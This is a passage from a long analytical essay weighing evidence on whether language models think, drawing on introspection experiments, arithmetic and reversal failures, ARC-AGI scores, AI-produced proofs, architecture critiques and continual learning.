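Claude's false account of its own addition raises the question of whether a model's reports about itself ever depend on what is happening inside it. Asking the model isn't enough to find out, because a model trained on human writing can describe inner states it doesn't have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments, first reported in 2025, that compare a model's reports with a known change to its activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections and almost never reported one that had not happened.

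This is harder to fake than it looks, because a pattern for volcanoes might push a model into talking about volcanoes but has no obvious link to the idea that someone has tampered with its thoughts. Other researchers have repeated the result in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ability is strongest when a model plays the assistant role it learned after pretraining.

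On a sceptical reading, the models detect only that something is odd. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models noticed an anomaly but often made up what the injected concept was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes another test, in which models could not reliably tell an injection from a comparable change to the text they were reading. Results also vary a good deal between models. In *Latent Introspection*, a document explaining introspection lowered a large Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38% but helped a Qwen model. Models that detect one injected concept in five, and often cannot identify it, have a real but very limited form of self-knowledge.

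In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude keeps a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. This account comes from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the company's research feed. Anthropic calls the set a global workspace, a term from a leading theory of consciousness which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain. The finding gives people who accept that theory a reason to take it seriously, but not people who think experience requires more than the right flow of information.

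### Would people pass the same tests?

Under a behavioural definition of cognition, it doesn't matter whether a model contains a map. How it handles detours does matter, because Chen and colleagues, the San Diego professors, say that a system with a world model must be able to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. The model trained on shortest routes fails this requirement badly, while the one trained on random walks mostly meets it.

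The evidence is clearest for the definition that requires internal states. Othello-GPT has states that correspond to the board and determine its moves, and Claude has a state for Texas that determines which capital it names. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as strong evidence of an internal representation of the board. Under this definition, transformers can have narrow cognition, one domain at a time. These findings refute the claim that the architecture permits only surface statistics. They don't show that a given model has such states for a given subject, and the shortest-route models are a reason not to assume it does.

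The results don't settle the dispute over grounded meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think concepts get their content from their relations to each other, and the swap from Texas to California is the sort of evidence they asked for. Bender and Koller could reply that Othello-GPT's board is a pattern among moves, and that only the researchers connect it to discs and squares.

People's models of the world are patchy too. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe asked students in San Diego to point towards Reno. Most pointed north-east, presumably because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is north-west of San Diego. A map drawn from answers like these would also contain impossible roads. The orbit test is even harder. Kepler and everyone else who predicted the planets' positions before 1687 did so without Newton's law. Failing to find that law cannot show a lack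 of cognition, though it does show that accurate prediction differs from explanation.

Claude's incorrect explanation about carrying the 1 resembles the mistakes people make when they explain their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

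The detour test is the one where people should do much better than the shortest-route models, because most drivers who know a city can get round a closed street. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. A driver who loses track can read a street sign, but the models had to work out their position using only a list of up to 99 moves.

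## What do the failures and successes show?

All three taxi models made illegal turns, two because they had almost no map of Manhattan and one because it sometimes lost track of its position on a good map. The illegal turns alone don't show whether a model lacked an ability or made a mistake in using it.

Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker is able to do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. A mistake is good evidence of missing competence if it persists under better conditions, such as more time, scratch paper or a clearer question. That is why the argument about Apple's puzzles turned so quickly to output limits and code. Right answers can overstate competence. A pupil who writes "56" after "7 × 8" may have worked it out or may remember it from the table. To find out, a teacher has to ask something the pupil cannot have seen before.

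### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on tasks that need only a few rules but take many steps. These included long multiplication and logic grid puzzles, in which clues such as "the person in the red house owns a cat" determine who lives where. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 was right 59% of the time. On larger problems, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

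Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The same happened with the logic puzzles. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen rather than applying the rules of multiplication. The partly correct answers fit this conclusion. For example, 347 × 826 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, and the models learned shortcuts of this kind without doing the rest of the calculation.

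Writing out steps has helped a great deal since 2023, when researchers suspected it could not cure the problem. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models without long reasoning still did very badly at multiplication, while models that could reason at length did much better. However, the latter used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, which is excessive compared with the nine small products and few carries a schoolchild needs. Commercial models now often use a calculator for large calculations.

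Small models that have to answer at once still get multiplication wrong, but their wrong answers can be partly right. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five such models 16,991 multiplication problems. One, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time. Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. Because the model could get the answer's rough size and the digit's parity right while getting the digit wrong, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether it can multiply. The parity pattern was weaker in two related models and absent from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so it reflects how some networks learned rather than a property of transformers in general.

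### Facts in reverse and undersized kiwis

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the child, such as Tom Cruise, but named the child only 33% of the time when given the parent. They also trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models, when given B, were no more likely to produce A than a random name, a failure they called the reversal curse.

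The reversal curse is a failure to recall facts from the weights, since models easily infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace the curse mainly to training only from left to right. They note that it does not affect BERT, an older transformer that learned by filling gaps using the words on both sides. Training on reversed sentences also reduces it. Making a model larger may not be enough to remove it, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. People have a milder version of the same problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

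The third well-known failure concerns school arithmetic. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and changed the names and numbers. If a model had learned to solve the problems, these changes should not have affected its score. Many models did worse, although the strongest were hardly affected. The drop suggests that the models that did worse had partly memorized the original problems.

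Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Scores fell by up to 65% among the weaker models and by about 17 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

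Children share this weakness. In a French experiment from 1979, researchers told 97 pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six calculated an age from those numbers. The usual explanation is that school problems had taught them to use every number they were given, and a model trained on similar problems could easily pick up the same habit.

Song and colleagues separate tasks on which models fail outright from tasks on which they do well until someone changes a detail. Among the failures they consider persistent are:

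- counting, including by reasoning models;
- combining two facts from different documents;
- recalling the latest of several updates when earlier ones interfere, which troubles models much more than people;
- predicting what someone with a false belief will do, once the wording of a standard test changes;
- judging how ordinary objects behave.

The survey calls many of these failures fundamental, meaning that they come from the architecture. But the causes it lists are much broader, including the direction of training, tokens that hide individual letters, and the biases of the people who wrote the text or rated the answers. Training the same architecture differently could remove several of these causes. Many of the studies it cites tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and o1-mini. The survey also says that even advanced models struggle to infer a rule from a few examples, which stopped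 being true within the year.

### Puzzles that nobody has practised

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test to separate ability from memory. In a 2019 paper he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out most of his mathematics, the idea is

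intelligence ≈ (skill reached × unfamiliarity of the task) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

A person who learns to play a new board game decently in an afternoon therefore scores higher than a program that needs ten million games to reach the same level.

His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus or ARC-AGI, consists of coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be "keep only the shape that has a hole in it", and it differs for each task. The tasks rely on notions that young children have, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside.

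People find the first version fairly easy but not trivial. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a 2024 study by LeGris and colleagues as a robust estimate of human performance. Participants in that study solved about 64% of the public evaluation tasks on average. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on a version 1 task and about 300 seconds on a version 2 task, which combines several rules.

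Base models did badly on version 1 for years, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports that they still do when they cannot reason before answering. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, searched through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. Reasoning models then did better than base models had.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
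|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner | about 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| 2025 | 2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | 2 (public tasks) | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's prompts and code | 75% |
| December 2026 | 2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
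| December 2026 | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The 75% was already well above human level, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The latest figures, from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), show that four teams passed 85% on version 2. Competition entries must run offline on modest hardware, so these were not the largest models.

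Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. A player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. It has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the level is worth

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Official runs stop at about five times the human count, and finishing at that limit would still earn 4%. Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% therefore means it failed to finish most levels.

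The human score of 100% on this test means that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. The foundation asked ten members of the public to try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

The way a model's memory worked strongly affected its score. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in this set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its earlier reasoning between moves. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the same effect about five weeks earlier with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had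 got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories.

So getting stuck on that game showed only that the model could not work out the rules while losing most of its train of thought at every move, which a person would struggle with too. The foundation has good reason to distrust elaborate set-ups. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, because the designers had built the set-up around a few games. This objection hardly applies to the memory adapter, which contains no strategy for any game.

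A more serious worry is that models remember similar tasks from training. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on version 2, the model's reasoning referred to colours by ARC's own numbering, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The foundation believes that frontier models have seen a great deal of ARC-like material, and that a developer could generate millions of practice tasks and train on the solutions. That would weaken versions 1 and 2 as tests of unfamiliar problems. Such practice is less useful for version 3, because its private games share few mechanics with the public ones. But if developers had started training models on similar games, we would also expect a jump like the one from 8% to 63% between July and September.

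Models now learn a new game in fewer moves than most people do, but they have far more prior experience than any person could have. Version 3 counts only actions in the game, not the thinking between them or the trillions of tokens used in training. Chollet's definition includes those tokens in the denominator, so the result is harder to interpret by that definition than it looks on the leaderboard.

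The foundation also argues that models reason well only about subjects their training covered, whereas "human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge". The claim about models is plausible, but the claim about people overstates their ability. When psychologists ask students which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule about letters and numbers, usually only about one in ten gets it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a problem with the same logic, but about checking whether people in a bar were old enough to drink beer, and nearly three quarters solved it.

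### Eighty years of unit distances

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI partly because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about networks that stay connected whichever single link you remove. According to the conjecture, every such network has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Neither "it thinks" nor "it only parrots" easily describes a model that can prove this but gets stuck on a game most people can finish in minutes.

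The clearest case against recall is Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, from 1946. Place n points on a plane. How many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four neighbours and two points share each pair. Erdős found a way to do better. In a grid of whole-number points, every point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If one shrinks the grid until √65 becomes 1, there are about 8n pairs. Numbers with more such sums do better still, and for a well-chosen grid the count grows like

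n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. As n increases, the exponent sinks slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this is unavoidable, meaning that no way of arranging the points could keep the exponent a fixed amount above 1.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. A disproof has to show that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) unit distances. Nobody had known of any such sets, and in eighty years of papers on the problem, mathematicians had mostly expected that none existed. A model that continued the consensus would therefore have tried to prove the conjecture.

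It is reasonable to suspect that a model credited with solving an open problem has only recalled a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Erdős's list, but the model had found published solutions that the list's maintainer did not know about. It is hard to believe that a solution to the unit distance problem went unnoticed in the same way, because specialists had watched that problem closely for decades. The model behind that result certainly learned its techniques from the literature, as every mathematician does.

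There have been other results like this. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proofs that VP ≠ VNP followed in November. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Levent Alpöge and Claude worked on that one together. The strong form of the parrot claim, that models only recombine text and so must fail on new problems, is therefore false.

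### Thinking, or search with checking?

One reading of these results is that the models think. They form an idea of how a problem works, follow it, notice when it fails and try something better, which people call thinking when a mathematician does it. The other reading is that they produce a huge number of candidate solutions and keep whatever passes a check. ARC Prize's organisers lean towards the second reading for mathematics. According to Faisal, they say frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. The organisers are building a fourth version of the test, due in early 2027, that focuses on inventing ideas instead of applying known ones.

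The best ARC systems search for solutions and check them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write a program for each puzzle and test it. In the version 3 games, they try a hypothesis with a few moves and record in files which rules they have confirmed or ruled out. This system scored 87% on version 2 and 76% on version 3 without changing any weights during the test games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as code, test the code against everything observed so far, and plan inside it. They scored about 99%, but on the easier public games, and they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

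Search without good guesses does not get nearly as far. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program searcher with no neural network. It solved 13% of the public tasks in ARC version 2, far below 91%, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. That is impressive for so little computation, and it shows that some ARC puzzles need no language model.

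In mathematics the gap is far wider. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens, and a checker that only accepts or rejects a finished proof gives almost no hint about where to look. Testing arrangements one by one could not have settled Erdős's conjecture either, because it concerns arbitrarily large n. Whatever search took place, it succeeded mainly because the model was good at selecting which ideas to try. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence exists to avoid this kind of explosion in the number of possibilities, so on their view a search this well guided already counts as intelligent, even if it includes many failed attempts, as mathematicians' own work does.

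We can still distinguish thinking from mainly making many attempts by examining the failed attempts. If a model relies mainly on making many attempts, its success rate should fall sharply when someone caps their number or removes the checker, and harder problems should need many times more attempts. If it thinks, most of its early attempts should be sensible, and solving one problem should reduce the attempts it needs on the next problem of the same kind.

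Version 3 of ARC comes close to this test because every move counts against the player. Blind trial and error would have ruined Astra's score, but Astra beat the median person on nearly every level. It is quite possible, consistent with the search reading, that the trial and error moved into Astra's reasoning, where the benchmark does not count it. But a model can try out moves in its reasoning only if it has an accurate version of the game there, so this kind of search depends on a world model. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up.

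For the proofs, the equivalent evidence would be complete logs, which would show how many approaches the model abandoned and whether it dropped them because a checker had rejected them or because it could see that they would not work. OpenAI's account dates the local smoothing proof to 18 October and its translation into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, to the next day. This suggests that Lean did not guide the search, although the model may have done plenty of its own checking.

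The foundation predicts that reasoning models can automate a subject only where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing this prediction could also settle much of the matter. If the search reading is right, the models' ability should end roughly where exact checks are no longer available, but if the other reading is right, it should carry over, with some loss, to work such as the judgment tasks METR has tried.

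## Is the architecture what holds models back?

Developers choose a model's architecture, its training objective, its data and the software around it, and any of these could cause a gap in what the model can do. Critics who accept the proofs point to such gaps. For example, a model that has settled an eighty-year-old conjecture starts its next conversation with the same weights as before. Some of these critics conclude that the field needs a different architecture. If changing the objective, data or software closes a gap while the architecture stays the same, the architecture was not the cause.

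### What four critics find missing

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model they can plan with. He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company, AMI Labs, to build a world model. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes his view that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions". Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he still called them useful but not a route to real intelligence.

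Part of his case is about data. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun has estimated that a young child takes in roughly as much data, mostly through sight, as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person hundreds of thousands of years to read. That is a good reason to train on video, but transformers can process video too. It explains human intelligence less well, because children born blind learn to reason without most of that data.

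The term "world model" is also vague. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying that it has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC's unfamiliar games suggests that it could predict the effects of its moves there. LeCun's claim is more plausible for the physical world, where Mitchell says language models often make mistakes, for instance when a user uploads a map and asks about it.

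Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants systems that learn from experience for as long as they run. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models are a dead end because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. His criticism is mainly of the training objective. Reinforcement learning already exposes transformers to the results of their actions, but developers normally stop this training before release.

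Sutskever told the same podcaster two months later that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and won contests, but had less general ability than a friend who practised for 100 hours. He said he had ideas about the cause but could not discuss them. Blaming the transformer would require evidence that a different architecture can learn as much from less data. The BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of text, about what a child has heard by the early teens. Modified transformers won in both of its first two years.

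Marcus wants AI systems to use explicit symbols and rules. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this idea, because they did better when they could write and run code. According to French Tech Journal, which follows LeCun's company, both Marcus and LeCun have since said that they were criticising a "pure LLM". That clarification is fair, but it greatly narrows their case. If a code interpreter supplies the missing symbols, the gap was in the surrounding software, and developers have largely filled it.

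### Remembering Monday's correction

Critics most often point to lasting learning as the ability models lack. Suppose an office uses a model to draft invoices, and on Monday a clerk tells it that one client needs an order number on every invoice. There are several ways the model might still get this right on Tuesday.

A correction made in one session is lost if the next session starts with an empty context and nobody has changed the weights. The transformer architecture doesn't require this. A training program could keep adjusting the weights after release, but developers have reasons not to let it. One set of weights serves millions of people, and safety tests on the released model would no longer describe the one in use. New training can also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which psychologists described in small networks in 1989.

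In 2024 Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in Nature that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained convolutional networks, an older design for images, on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on a new task fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. Resetting a few little-used units throughout training prevented most of the loss. These networks had no attention, so the problem came from the usual training method, and a successor to the transformer that learned the same way could well have it too.

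Alternatively, the office could keep Monday's conversation in the context window, the text that the model can read at once. Pachocki regards this as the main route to continual learning. In an April 2026 interview, published in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he agreed that continual learning is the goal but was puzzled that new labs treat it as a neglected problem. He said people were excited about GPT-3 because it could learn from examples in its prompt. In his view, the purpose of reinforcement learning is to make models better at learning from context, which already takes less data than reinforcement learning does.

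Pachocki is right that this is real learning. Lake and Baroni's transformer picked up an invented language with its weights frozen. But his argument is stronger on learning quickly than on remembering for long. For each token in the window, the model stores a key and a value in every layer. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, where each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number:

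2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 328,000 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take up about 330 gigabytes, more than the model itself. A person could read a million tokens in about 50 hours, so the context window holds little more than a working week of reading, while an experienced clerk draws on years of experience.

External memory takes fewer resources. The software saves a note about a client, for example, and adds it to a later prompt. This works well for facts and rules, provided the software finds the right note. Changes of this kind can make a very large difference, as GPT-6 Astra's memory adapter showed. Notes are less suited to skills such as riding a bicycle, which people can't learn by rereading a description of an earlier attempt.

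The remaining option is to update weights during use. In 2024 Yu Sun and colleagues built layers whose memory is itself a small network with weights W. For each new token x, the layer takes a training step that lowers an error ℓ:

W_new = W_old − η ∇ℓ(W_old; x)

Here η sets the size of the step. They tested models of 125 million to 1.3 billion weights, which did about as well as a transformer or better and kept improving as the text got longer. Google's Titans, from around the end of that year, adjusts its memory more when a token is surprising, and its largest version had 760 million weights. But these designs address the computing resources a long context needs more than the loss of Monday's correction. In Sun's design, the inner weights return to a common starting point when a new text begins. To keep the correction, the office would have to save its own copy of the updated weights, which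 is another form of external memory.

Developers can already make a correction last from one day to the next, but they do not yet have a proven way to turn years of varied experience into lasting skill without damaging what the model knew before. Sutton is right that this is a serious gap, but most of it comes from how neural networks learn and how companies run them.

### Direct comparisons

Architecture has mattered a great deal in the past. Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs, which read one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from switching to transformers. If an old design needs computation C to reach some loss and a new one needs C/g, the gain is g.

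Switching to the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower loss, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 when they extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, that gain accounts for 72% of the efficiency improvements they could trace since 2012. Refinements to the transformer after 2017 mostly gained less than a factor of two each and did not make it improve faster with scale.

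The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth of GPT-3's, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. Engineers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. Even so, the result gives some support to people who expect another big jump. According to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Sam Altman of OpenAI is one of them. But a more efficient design reaches a given loss with less compute, which doesn't show that the older design could never have reached it.

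Recurrence has returned in hybrid models, which combine newer recurrent layers with some attention. The recurrent layers' fixed-size memory avoids the 330-gigabyte problem but loses detail. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with 8 billion weights, trained on the same data of up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A model built from recurrent Mamba layers without attention did worse than the transformer on tasks that required copying from the prompt. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times faster.

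Companies have since released larger hybrids. AI21's Jamba has 52 billion weights. Dubach reports that it uses one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and runs three times as fast as Mixtral, a transformer of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion weights and uses one full attention layer for every three layers that need less computation. So far the main benefits are higher speed and lower memory use. None of these comparisons shows a hybrid doing a kind of reasoning that a transformer cannot.

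Looped models, which reuse the same layers, address the limit on sequential steps more directly. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights in 2025 and found that extra loops improved its answers on reasoning tests. Later that year a team led by ByteDance trained looped models on 7.7 trillion tokens, and its largest, with 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. The saving is mostly in memory, because four loops through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion.

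### What LeCun's company has shown

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, short for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup onto a coaster. An encoder, Enc, turns each camera image o into a vector z, and a predictor, P, uses the current vector and a possible action a to predict the next vector. Training reduces the error

‖P(z_t, a_t) − Enc(o_{t+1})‖²

The system doesn't have to generate the next image, so it can ignore details such as reflections on the cup. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, tries out sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks the one that should end closest to the goal. It performs the first action, takes a new image and repeats the process.

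An encoder could reduce the error to zero without learning anything about the images, by giving every image the same vector. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, prevents this by forcing the vectors to spread out in a bell curve that has the same width in every direction.

AMI Labs argues that generating the next item works well for language but badly for sensor data, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier JEPA model from LeCun's group at Meta, plans an action in about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a method that generates pixels. The survey also notes that people and ordinary software cannot read JEPA's predictions, which are vectors.

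In October 2026 LeCun's collaborators published several improvements. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model and the choice of actions together. H-JEPA stacks three predictors, and the ones that predict further ahead set subgoals for the ones below (French Tech Journal, *AMI + JEPA*, 2026).

| System | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWAM | Tasks with a lot of physical contact | 28.6% | 89.7% |
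| LeWAM | Tasks with many steps | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| H-JEPA | Simulated maze, seen through a camera | 18% | 73% |

These are large gains on a known weakness of *LeWorldModel*, which could plan only a short way ahead. A third system, RoboJEPA, has predictors of up to 8 billion weights and controls several kinds of robot, and its developers report that planning improves predictably with computation. However, the figures in the table compare JEPA systems with earlier JEPA systems on control tasks. They support LeCun's view that predicting in an abstract space is a good way to control robots, but do not test his view that language models cannot reach general intelligence.

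Commercial results will take longer. According to Tech Times, AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and had no product by June. In September, Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that such companies still said little about what they would sell.

JEPA also departs less from the transformer than the public argument suggests. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel both use transformers for the encoder and the predictor. LeCun has changed the training objective and the data, but the models still rely heavily on attention. World Labs, a rival company, describes its world model in *Atlas* (2026) as a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer", so it also keeps the step-by-step generation that LeCun rejects.

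### Has success crowded out the alternatives?

A better architecture might exist without anyone looking for it. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. It took ten keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly attention was spread over them with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 as one keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 53.81% ended in AI.

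Lu and colleagues also counted "ideas", meaning nouns that appear in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas grew along an S-curve towards a higher ceiling, then fell below it. The fall was steeper after the transformer than after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They conclude that a dominant approach uses up the variety that its successor would have come from.

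This S-curve describes researchers' vocabulary, which could shrink even as models improve. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers* that people can express new ideas in old words, and that the study cannot separate the transformer's influence from that of the money and computing power that arrived in the same years. The study is also hard to use against transformers because it divides computer science into AI, systems and theory, so a researcher who leaves databases to work on JEPA counts as moving into AI. The figures show computer science concentrating on AI, which is weaker evidence that AI has concentrated on one architecture.

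The worry is still reasonable, and Gundlach and colleagues give a better reason for it. If an architecture's advantage appears only at large scale, small experiments will miss it, and few organisations can afford large ones. Automated research helps only partly. Dubach describes a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that lets an AI agent edit training code and test each change for five minutes. The agent found about 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had already tuned carefully, but such short tests could reject a successor to the transformer if its advantage appears only at large scale.

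### What still counts as a transformer

The transformer has changed a good deal since 2017. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward parts and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Hybrid models replace most of the attention, and looped models do not use a fixed number of steps.

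Other models keep the transformer but change how it generates text. LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, starts from a text full of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. Dubach reports that it matches Meta's Llama 3 of the same size and beats GPT-4o at recalling text in reverse. Since LLaDA is a transformer, its reverse recall is further evidence that the reversal curse comes from training in one direction.

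Dubach nevertheless writes of the architecture that "the ceiling is proved". His list of theorems includes GPT-4's multiplication score, which is a measurement of one old model, and a result about how much computation attention requires, which limits what is practical to compute. It is also unclear which systems such a ceiling would cover, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of their leading models. Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is a hybrid.

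If supporters of the architecture claim mean any network that relies on attention, they would also have to rule out V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel.

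## Why would progress follow an S-curve?

Testing the levelling claim requires a quantity to plot, whatever the best architecture turns out to be. Pretraining loss has the best-tested mathematics. Each increase in compute has always reduced it by less than the one before, so its curve has no S-shape. An S-curve can appear when people convert loss into a test score, or when one way of building models approaches its own limit.

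### The Chinchilla formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss L fell as a power of their size N:

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

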